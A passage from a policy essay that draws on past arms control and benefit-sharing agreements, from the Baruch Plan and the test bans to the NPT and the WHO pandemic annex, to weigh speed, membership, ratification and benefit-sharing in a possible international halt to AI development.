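Wide participation is riskier when membership includes access to raw inspection data, but most members don't need that access to vote on the rules. The American and Chinese governments are the ones most able to exploit each other's secrets. A halt can't work without both countries, so it would face its most serious secrecy problem even if no other country joined.

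## Speed, membership and consent in past security agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union made arms agreements for decades while spying on each other. Some involved only those two governments, and others involved most of the world. If inclusiveness causes delay, talks with fewer negotiators should have finished sooner. If domestic consent makes agreements last, those that legislatures ratified should have outlived the rest.

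The table compares nine cases and shows how long each took to produce a text, counted from the start of formal talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, is a comparison from outside arms control.

| Agreement | Negotiators | Time to a text | From signing to taking effect | Inspection | How long it held |
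|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | 12 | No agreement | Never | An international body would control and inspect nuclear plants | Never began |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 | 4 years 9 months | 2 months | None on site | Still in force |
| Intelsat interim agreements, 1964 | The US, Canada, Japan, Australia and a European bloc | 2 years | At once | None | 8½ years, then replaced as planned |
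| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 2 | 2½ years | 4 months | None on site | 30 years, until the US left |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 2 | 6 years | 6 months | On site | 31 years, until the US left |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | About 40 | 12 years | 4 years | Routine and short-notice | Still in force, though Syria broke it |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | 38, later 61 | Under 3 years | Not after 30 years | Sensors operate; site visits must wait | Few tests since 1996 |
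| Protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, 2001 | Over 50 | None after 6½ years | Never | Visits and investigations proposed | Never began |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | 7 | 20 months | 6 months | Extensive | 28 months, until the US left |

Agreements with more negotiators did not consistently take longer to write. Two governments needed six years for the INF Treaty, while the much larger group behind the 1996 test ban needed less than three. The number of governments seems to matter more after signing. Every agreement among seven or fewer governments took effect within six months, but the chemical weapons treaty took four years and the 1996 test ban has still not taken effect.

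### The leader offers universal control

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority to own or control every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb and to inspect other nuclear work. Under his plan, no government could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

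Five days later, the Soviet representative Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan couldn't work without Soviet agreement, so the vote did not put it into effect.

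Almost everyone on the commission agreed, so its size doesn't explain this failure. The obstacle was one great power, the Soviet Union, which was behind and would have had to open its territory and abandon its own project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm before it could check whether anyone else was building a bomb. Amodei's September proposal creates a similar difficulty for China.

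The Baruch Plan is an imperfect test of whether universal control can work. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945 and might have refused any terms. He also had reasons to doubt the offer, since the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, and in August Congress restricted the sharing of atomic secrets even with allies. The case shows that inviting everyone to join doesn't help much if a rival thinks the terms favour the state that wrote them. We don't know whether the Soviet Union would have accepted terms it had helped to write.

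### Three powers and a narrower ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests in October 1958. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how public fear of radioactive fallout put pressure on all three governments. Earlier that year, scientists from both sides of the Cold War had estimated that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton, the force of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. But inspectors might still have to visit a site to tell a small underground test from an earthquake.

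The three governments couldn't agree on these visits. The Soviet Union at first demanded what amounted to a veto over them. By the end of 1962, Khrushchev was suggesting he might accept two or three a year. American officials thought eight to ten would be enough to deter cheating, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Years of talks reduced the gap to about three visits a year but didn't close it.

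The need for Senate consent made it harder to compromise on inspections. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would have accepted an imperfect inspection system, but conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one, and a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Khrushchev later wrote that he had objected to inspectors because they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, which is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe in their model of arms control.

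In July 1963, the negotiators left underground tests out of the nuclear test ban and agreed on a text in ten days. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving them out removed the need for on-site inspections. The number of parties hadn't changed, so it can't explain the sudden progress. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had also made both sides more eager to agree. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes that years of discussion had already reduced their differences, so the ten days make the process look faster than it was.

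France and China stayed outside the treaty. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev agreed to drop France from the list of original signatories after the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, accepted that France should join later. France never joined, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China by getting as many countries as possible to sign. More than a hundred countries joined, but this did not stop the Chinese programme.

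Including China probably wouldn't have changed that. In October 1962, a senior CIA official had already predicted that China would continue its programme and that the Soviet Union was unlikely to gain enough influence to stop it. Kennedy asked Harriman to find out whether Moscow would take joint action against the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A halt led by the United States and China might require the same kind of joint action against a third country.

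The treaty reduced fallout, but it didn't slow the arms race. Burr and Montford argue that it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, supported the treaty in the Senate only after the White House accepted their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. Getting their consent helped the treaty take effect, but it also protected the underground testing that the treaty still allowed.

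### The list of 44

Talks on a complete nuclear test ban resumed in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that had 38 members and decided by consensus. The talks produced a treaty in under three years, but it can't take legal effect until 44 named countries with nuclear reactors or research programmes have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 countries had joined by this summer. Nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

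Johnson (2009) shows in *Unfinished Business* that a few powerful governments were largely responsible for this rule. Japan had suggested that the treaty take effect after any 30 countries ratified it, and Australia had suggested 60. Britain, Russia and China insisted on requiring ratification by India, Pakistan and Israel, which could make nuclear weapons and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. British officials expected a strict rule to reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India isolated. Instead, India withdrew its stations from the planned monitoring network, and Pakistan refused to sign before India did.

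Haste also played a part. The chairman, Jaap Ramaker, put a strict version of the rule in his draft of May 1996. Dutch officials told Johnson that Ramaker feared losing Russia and China without it, and Ramaker later described it as a placeholder. Russia then declared that it regarded the rule as final. Some twenty delegations had publicly committed to finishing by 28 June, so Ramaker had little time to find an alternative.

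A former American official recalled a private memo in which Russia suggested that, if the talks missed their September deadline, the five recognised nuclear powers should sign a treaty and open it to others. If the memo existed, Russia would have accepted a much looser rule, but hardly anyone negotiating in Geneva knew about it. Knowing about the memo might have made Ramaker more willing to resist the strict rule.

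India then blocked the text. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* records that India objected mainly to the rule about the 44 countries and to the lack of a deadline for the nuclear powers to disarm. Australia took the same text to the United Nations General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to three, according to The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*. India's veto delayed the text by about three weeks, while the 44-country rule, which the great powers had demanded, has kept it from taking legal force for thirty years.

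Even without India on the list, the treaty would not be in force, because the United States and China haven't ratified it. The rule the United States preferred, which required ratification by only the five nuclear powers and some number of other countries, would have failed for the same reason. In August 1996, India proposed that any 65 ratifications should be enough. Johnson counts 148 by the end of 2008, so under India's rule the treaty would have taken effect years ago, though it wouldn't have bound the countries that refused to ratify.

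Most countries have stopped testing anyway. The Korea Times reports fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) concludes that all signatories are complying, although President Trump has accused Russia and China of secret tests, which they deny. The treaty may be only partly responsible, since Russia and the United States had suspended testing before the talks began.

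The monitoring network also works even though the treaty isn't in force. In 2006, when the network was 60% complete, 20 of its stations detected North Korea's first test. But inspectors can't visit a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect. Even then, at least 30 of the 51 members of its council would have to approve each visit, a requirement the United States accepted to win China's signature. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, short-notice inspections go ahead unless its council votes to stop them, which makes them hard to block.

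### Chemical and biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so from 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add them. Rissanen (2001), in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*, says more than fifty countries regularly attended the talks, where decisions required consensus. On 25 July 2001, the United States rejected the chairman's draft and any further negotiation on it. A State Department spokesman said the draft would not improve America's ability to verify compliance and would put national interests at risk, according to International Information Programs (2001), a US government news service.

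A single country's objection ended the talks on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) argues that they would have failed anyway. Ward blames the mandate that members agreed in 1994, which won everyone's consent by including every bloc's demands. He was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, so he had reason to defend its conduct, but he also knew the negotiations well.

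Russia made a discussion of definitions a condition of its agreement. It then used the discussion to propose that laboratories holding less than set quantities of dangerous germs and toxins should count as compliant. Ward suspects that Russia wanted to protect an illegal weapons programme. Thresholds on computing power in an AI treaty could similarly protect a developer doing dangerous work just below the limit.

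Developing countries and China wanted more aid and trade. In 1999, they proposed that visits to help laboratories take priority over random visits to check them. In a year with enough requests for help, inspectors would have made no random visits. Iran, India, Pakistan and China also led an effort to let an independent panel overrule countries that refused to export sensitive biological equipment. A country defending its refusal might have had to show the panel secret intelligence.

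These proposals are clear examples of dilution, and the second would have let benefit-sharing directly reduce inspection. However, the chairman's draft left out most of them. In the two days before the American announcement, delegates speaking for more than fifty of the roughly 55 countries involved backed the draft as the basis for a final decision. That makes Ward's claim that failure was inevitable less convincing.

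Some of those countries may have been planning further demands. In May, China, Pakistan and Iran had tried to return to an earlier draft with all its disagreements. *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* (Rissanen, 2001) lists Iran among the harshest critics of the American decision, but Ward thinks the United States was a convenient scapegoat for countries that had caused trouble themselves. Once Washington had refused, those countries never had to show whether they would accept the draft. The Arms Control Association reports that at a conference that December, the United States was the only country in favour of ending the group's mandate.

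The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a large group working by consensus can agree on strong inspections. About forty countries negotiated it in Geneva, starting with a working group in 1980. Much of the delay came from the two countries with the largest stockpiles. The Soviet Union rejected mandatory short-notice inspections until 1987, and until May 1991 the United States insisted on keeping a small part of its stockpile. After the United States dropped this demand, negotiators finished the text in only sixteen months.

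Chemical weapons are also easier to detect than biological ones. Ward points out that a few kilograms of a biological agent could sicken or kill thousands of people, and that the equipment to make it might fit in a single room. Most of that equipment has peaceful uses too. A halt to AI would have to deal with both large data centres, which are hard to hide, and research on algorithms, which isn't.

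The Chemical Weapons Convention needed only 65 ratifications, from any countries, to take effect. No single country could block it, which made staying out less attractive. Johnson describes how President Clinton's administration used this to persuade reluctant senators, who had to choose between joining and letting the convention start without American influence over important decisions. The United States joined in April 1997, just before the convention took effect. The convention did not end all chemical attacks. Wasil and colleagues report that Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, and lost some of its membership rights as a result.

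Ryan and Ward draw different lessons from the biological weapons talks. Ryan thinks the difficulty of designing inspections is a reason to start early and invest more in verification. Ward emphasises the need to stop countries from diverting inspection talks to other subjects. Both could be right, because technical work on inspection can begin before governments agree on a mandate. For an AI halt, a mandate limited to inspection would leave less room to bargain over trade and aid, but countries that want those benefits may then refuse to take part.

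### A quick start with a promise to renegotiate

Intelsat, MacAskill's model for a joint AGI project, began with a small group and added more members later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Congress committed the United States to an international satellite system in August 1962. Two years later, the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965.

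American officials kept the talks away from the United Nations because they feared the Soviet Union would delay them. They also wanted votes to depend on how much each country used the system, but expected developing countries to demand one vote per country. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc to gain bargaining power, which sped up the talks because the United States didn't have to deal with each country separately.

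Under the interim terms, the United States started with about 60% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed its votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points between them, so at least 4 had to come from Europe. On budgets, contracts and a few other matters, 8.5 points were enough after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but couldn't block them if the other three sided with the United States. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

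Europe accepted these terms because it lacked the technology to build a rival system and because the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later. The permanent organisation would be open to any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications. Everyone expected Europe's technology to improve, which would strengthen its bargaining position. The American negotiators accepted this future loss of influence in return for control over early decisions, such as the type of satellite, but tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

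The second round of talks opened in February 1969, and its terms took effect four years later. The first round had taken half as long, but the delay did little harm because Intelsat's satellites were already working and reached every inhabited continent in 1969.

The United States made several concessions:

- Its share of the votes could no longer exceed 40%, however much it used the system.
- COMSAT, the American company that managed the satellites, handed management over to Intelsat by 1979.
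- Members could set up separate regional systems, which the interim terms had forbidden.
- A new assembly gave every member country one vote, although votes on some other matters still depended on use.

This is a real example of a narrow start leading to wider membership, an approach that looked attractive in the earlier calculations if outsiders remain willing to join. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the United States expected its lead to shrink and needed other countries to provide radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their territory. Forethought acknowledges that an AI leader whose advantage is growing may be less willing to give up influence later.

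Intelsat could also survive competition, whereas a halt might not survive a rival AI project. The Soviet Union launched a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small and did not harm Intelsat's satellites. Forethought thinks the telephone company AT&T could probably have built an international network sooner than Intelsat in the 1960s, though it would have served mainly rich countries. The US government accepted some delay because it wanted to win support in developing countries during the Cold War.

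### Whether ratification makes agreements last

The Iran nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. President Obama never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. In September 2015, 58 of the 100 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution against the deal, two short of the 60 needed. President Trump withdrew in May 2018, 28 months after the deal took effect. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran at first kept to the deal after the withdrawal, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened. United Nations sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025.

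The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5. Each lasted about thirty years before a president withdrew, more than ten times as long as the United States stayed in the Iran deal. Ratification may have helped the treaties last, but the votes may mainly reflect how popular each agreement already was. Presidents tend to seek ratification when they expect to win, and broad political support can keep an agreement in force whether or not the Senate votes on it. The Iran deal had no chance of winning two-thirds of the Senate, so requiring ratification would have prevented the deal instead of making it last.

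American restraint on nuclear testing has lasted longer than either treaty, even though the Senate rejected the test ban in 1999. The ban was the first security treaty the Senate had turned down since the Treaty of Versailles, according to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats. President Clinton promised to continue the moratorium anyway, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. Congress had started the moratorium by law, so it had some domestic consent. It may not last much longer, because Trump announced in October 2025 that he intended to resume testing, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

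President George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty because he wanted missile defences that it prohibited. The Trump administration left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned. It also complained that China, which the treaty didn't cover, could build such missiles freely. These reasons had little to do with how the Senate had voted on ratification decades earlier. An AI pact between the United States and China would face the same pressure if a third country caught up, even if both legislatures had approved it.

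Ratification may also do little to restrain a government that dominates its own legislature. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia stopped inspections under New START, a ratified treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Both countries said they would continue to respect the limits, but this was harder to confirm without inspections.

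US presidents withdrew from both the ABM and INF treaties without a new Senate vote. Congress can make leaving harder, as it did in December 2023 when it passed a law that forbids a president to withdraw from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar law for an AI halt would give domestic consent more force, because a new president would need support in Congress to leave. It could also make the original agreement harder to pass, since senators might hesitate to approve something their successors couldn't easily end.

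### Few cases and slower technologies

Nine cases can't show how much each factor matters, because they differ in many ways at once. The 1996 test ban had more parties than the 1963 one, but it also banned more, involved inspections and came after the Cold War. Historians also know more about talks that produced a treaty or failed publicly than about ideas that governments dropped in private. Russia's reported five-power proposal, for example, might have led to a quick treaty or to nothing. MIRI itself considers past arms agreements unsatisfactory models for why governments would start a halt or how long they would keep it.

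The pace of AI also makes delays more harmful than they were in most of these cases. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP when talks begin would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP after the 31 months that negotiators spent on the text of the 1996 test ban. After the six and a half years of the biological weapons talks, it would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the lowest threshold in MIRI's draft halt.

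Governments may also hurry to do what they expect a treaty to forbid. In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union carried out last-minute nuclear tests before a moratorium began. France and China tested during the test-ban talks of the 1990s, and China held its last test on 29 July 1996, just before announcing its own moratorium. AI companies that expected a limit on training runs would have a similar reason to start large ones early.

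One way to limit this danger is to stop first and negotiate afterwards. The three nuclear powers did this in late 1958, without inspections, and their moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union broke it in September 1961. The United States began underground tests two weeks later but didn't resume atmospheric tests until the following spring. In AI, a head start of several months could be enough for a close rival to overtake the leader.

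## What past benefit-sharing bargains gained and spread

Countries that accept limits on a technology usually want something in return. In the talks on biological weapons, developing countries asked for aid and trade, and some of their demands would have weakened inspections. In AI talks, the choice of benefits would matter a lot, because some would help a country build the systems that the agreement forbids.

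*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides benefit-sharing into development resources (chips, data, skilled people and training methods), access to finished systems, and a share of the money AI earns.

Sharing development resources carries the greatest risk of diffusion, because a country with chips and the skill to use them can train a new model without safeguards. The risk grows after delivery because algorithms improve. At the rate of progress Scher and colleagues cite, the same chips could, two years from now, train a model that would take nine times as much computation today. Renting out chips over the internet is safer than delivering them, since the owner can switch off the service.

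Access to finished systems is less risky if people use them over the internet, because the company can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, so open weights can be as risky as shared chips. Money carries the least risk, but it can buy chips, so a cash payment is only safe if someone controls chip sales.

The value of a shared benefit depends on what the recipient lacks. For most poor countries, money is probably worth the most because they can spend it on whatever they need. Dennis and colleagues point out that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Access to AI systems would be worth less to people without reliable internet. Price is also an obstacle, since a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription in January 2025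 cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Chips help least in countries where few people can use them, and in 2022 reportedly only one in five AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

A government that wants its own AI industry would rank these benefits differently and put chips and training first, though these are the most dangerous to share. Clare, Manning and Dennis, who summarised the report for GovAI, add that money may do little for countries that want to take part in developing AI.

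### The nuclear bargain

The best-known bargain of this kind is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers. All other members give up nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and the other members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, which members able to help are supposed to share.

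Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its membership of about 190 overstates its coverage. Most members had neither the means nor a strong wish to build a bomb, while India, Israel and Pakistan, which had both, never joined and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Wasil and colleagues count the IAEA's help with nuclear energy among the incentives to join. But many governments also wanted to stop their neighbours from building bombs or to please an ally, so the number of members doesn't show how much the offer of technology mattered.

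Some treaty members cheated. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors then found that Iran had violated the treaty. Much of Iran's enrichment technology came from the black-market network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had taken centrifuge designs from a civilian project in the Netherlands in the 1970s. Refusing to share this technology through official channels would not have stopped him from stealing it.

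Suppliers that share nuclear technology without inspecting its use can end up helping the recipient make a nuclear explosive, as happened with India. In 1956, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and used it in a nuclear explosion in May 1974, which it called peaceful. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor and the scientists who had learned to run it. Supplier countries then formed a group to set common rules for nuclear exports.

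India's nuclear test shows that a promise of peaceful use is weak protection when nobody can check it and the recipient keeps the technology after breaking the promise. India never joined the NPT, so the test isn't evidence that the treaty's own bargain failed.

### Whether civilian nuclear aid spreads weapons

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined whether civilian help leads to weapons more generally, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. After adjusting for other influences such as wealth, industry and military threats, it found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to acquire a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, raised the risk.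 Fuhrmann argues that such help makes a weapons programme cheaper and gives leaders more confidence that it will succeed.

It is hard to establish whether civilian nuclear help leads countries to seek weapons, because a government that already wants a bomb has reason to seek that help as training and cover. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so a few cases can strongly affect the estimates.

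Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb*, published the same year, focuses on more sensitive help, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material and plants that can produce it. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. If sensitive help explains most of the danger, suppliers could keep sharing ordinary reactors while refusing a short list of technologies.

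In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepts that such programmes make a country more able to build a bomb. But he argues that they also attract attention, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and give the country more to lose from sanctions.

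In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. It cancelled the purchase in early 1976, after the United States threatened to withhold finance for a nuclear power station. The United States had also put the wider alliance in doubt, and South Korea depended on American troops, so the threat to withhold finance may not have been the deciding factor.

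Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right because they measure different things. The agreements Fuhrmann studied include training and research reactors, which remain useful after the supplier leaves. Miller studied energy programmes, which often need foreign fuel and parts for decades. Both kinds of help increase a country's ability to build weapons, but a supplier can withhold fuel and parts that the country still needs.

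Suppose a country has a 20% chance of trying to build a weapon and a 10% chance of succeeding if it tries, for a total risk of 2%. If aid raises the chance of success to 30% and changes nothing else, the risk rises to 6%. But if the aid also gives the country so much to lose that its chance of trying falls to 5%, the risk is 1.5%. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to AI. A benefit that increases a country's ability to build dangerous AI reduces the risk only if it cuts the chance of trying by a larger factor than it raises the chance of success.

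A 1994 deal with North Korea depended on continuing supply. North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and the United States promised two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. The freeze lasted eight years under IAEA monitoring, but the new reactors fell far behind schedule. In 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and restarted its old reactor. An eight-year halt to AI development could still be very valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

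### Paying countries to give up a harmful product

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. It took effect in 1989 without China or India. Both countries expected to make many more refrigerators, and the substitutes for CFCs were more expensive.

In 1990, the protocol's members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more if additional countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Eventually every member of the United Nations ratified the protocol.

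Countries had reasons besides money to join, since the protocol restricted trade with countries outside it and gave developing countries about ten extra years to meet its limits. But China and India had asked for help with the costs before joining, so the fund probably made a difference.

The fund avoided the problem with nuclear aid because it paid for new equipment and factory conversions that posed little security risk. A government that took the money and broke its promise would gain a better refrigerator factory but be no closer to building a weapon. Cheating was also fairly easy to detect. In 2018, scientists reported that air measurements showed rising emissions of a banned CFC, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. A secret AI training run would leave no comparable trace in the air, so paying countries to join a halt wouldn't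 replace inspections.

Payments can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop. Under a separate climate scheme, chemical plants earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas they produced as waste. The credits were worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas, and some plants appear to have produced more of it to earn more credits. If a fund paid countries to close dangerous AI projects, other countries might start projects to get paid. Paying every member for each year of verified compliance would reduce this temptation but would cost more, because countries without AI projects would also be paid.

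The fund's voting rules have protected both donors and recipients. Its executive committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can set terms or spend the money without support from members of the other.

### Indonesia withholds its viruses

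In the ozone talks, developing countries had bargaining power because they could have cancelled out the rich countries' cuts. In a later dispute over bird flu, Indonesia had bargaining power because other countries needed its virus samples.

Laboratories around the world had long sent influenza samples to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which passed viruses to vaccine makers. By early 2007, Indonesia had stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more people there than in any other country. The government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesian officials objected that their country supplied the virus for free but would struggle to afford the vaccine or obtain enough of it.

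Ryan predicts this kind of response from excluded states, though Indonesia broke with an established practice rather than a clear legal rule. Its refusal also made everyone less safe, including Indonesians, because scientists elsewhere found it harder to track changes in the virus.

The refusal led to a bargain in May 2011, when WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. Companies that use the network contribute $28 million a year in total. Vaccine makers also sign contracts that may require them, for example, to donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it. The framework, which took four years to negotiate, isn't a treaty, but the contracts are legally binding. Only a new influenza pandemic would show whether companies and their home governments will let the vaccine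 go abroad when everyone wants it.

Indonesia could force a negotiation because it had something others couldn't easily replace. Taiwan and the Netherlands have a similar advantage in AI because of their place in the chip industry. A country outside that industry could still refuse to search for hidden data centres or smuggled chips, but the refusal would matter only if someone tried to hide them there.

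### A treaty that waits for its annex

After Covid-19, countries had the same argument about all pathogens that might cause a pandemic. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks, but left the rules for sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits to an annex. Countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is complete, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

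The negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly, which governs the WHO, gave them another year, as Buder (2026) reports in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. In July, the negotiators discussed one proposal from a group of African countries and another from the European Union. Both would require legally binding contracts, but the proposals differ on where to keep samples and data and on when a company's duty to share benefits would begin.

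Under the African proposal, countries or regions would keep their own samples and data. A manufacturer would have to sign an access agreement with them and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using the samples or data. Countries would be more certain of getting something in return, but the extra steps could delay a vaccine in an emergency.

Genetic data makes the bargain harder to enforce, because a company may be able to develop a vaccine from a downloaded sequence without receiving a physical sample. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want to allow anonymous access to these sequences. That would make it very hard to tell which companies owe something in return. AI has a similar problem, because nobody can reliably enforce conditions on anonymous users who download a model's weights.

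Negotiators also disagree about how much of the contracts to settle in advance. Buder says the annex could include complete standard contracts, or set minimum terms and leave the WHO to negotiate the rest with each manufacturer. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that more than 80 countries had submitted draft contracts by December 2025, and that developing countries were still pressing for binding terms in September. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, writes that some delegations at that meeting saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. He works for the Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries' interests.

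The annex was still unfinished after the November meeting. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports significant progress, with three more sessions planned from January to March. Even if governments meet the target, the dispute over benefits will have delayed the treaty's signing by two years.

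This is strong evidence that benefit-sharing can cause delay, but either side could end the dispute. Developing countries could accept weaker guarantees, or rich countries could accept stronger ones. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria, speaking for the African countries at the November meeting, rejected what it called "access by design and benefit by convenience". Pakistan argued that countries would share quickly if they could see what they would receive.

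Past bargains give them some reason to want firm promises first. A Sense of Place Magazine's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2026) reports that Ramesh Thakur, a former United Nations official and critic of the WHO, compares the pandemic bargain to the NPT. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accepted binding duties, but the nuclear powers' promise to disarm was vague and remains unfulfilled.

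A two-year delay would be much more harmful when the goal is to halt AI development. At the 1% monthly risk of catastrophe assumed in the earlier calculation, waiting 24 months would mean a 21% chance of disaster before the halt began. The Montreal Protocol avoided such a delay by starting with the countries that used most of the CFCs, then creating the fund to bring in others. A halt could likewise start with the United States and China. Starting with a few countries is harder for the Pandemic Agreement because a new disease could appear anywhere, and rich countries need access to samples from wherever it does.

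### Access to AI in return for compliance

Several proposals for AI would tie benefits to safety rules. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests an international agency that would promote access to AI and check whether countries regulate advanced systems properly. A separate agreement would allow only countries that met its standards to import advanced chips. MIRI's draft agreement for a halt also makes chip sales depend on membership, and MacAskill's joint project would give shares to outsiders that comply.

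Belfield thinks controlling chips could be easier than controlling nuclear supplies. He reports that each item on the nuclear suppliers' list of civilian goods with military uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He would start with a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique ID, then track sales and audit random samples, and later add security features to the chips. The system might take years or decades to build, and Belfield accepts that it would be much less useful if better algorithms, or splitting training across many sites, reduced the need for large data centres.

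Dennis and colleagues suggest that the United States could propose a bargain like Atoms for Peace, its 1950s programme to promote civilian nuclear technology. That precedent isn't entirely encouraging, since India acquired its reactor during the same period. An AI agreement would need inspections from the first delivery and should favour benefits that the provider can withdraw.

| Benefit | What the provider can stop after a breach | What the recipient keeps |
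|---|---|---|
| Chips | Repairs, software updates and later deliveries | The chips, until they fail |
| Rented computing power | The service | Any models it has trained and copied |
| Use of a model over the internet | The service | Work the model has already done |
| Model weights | Later versions | A working copy of the model |
| Training for researchers | Later courses | Their skills |
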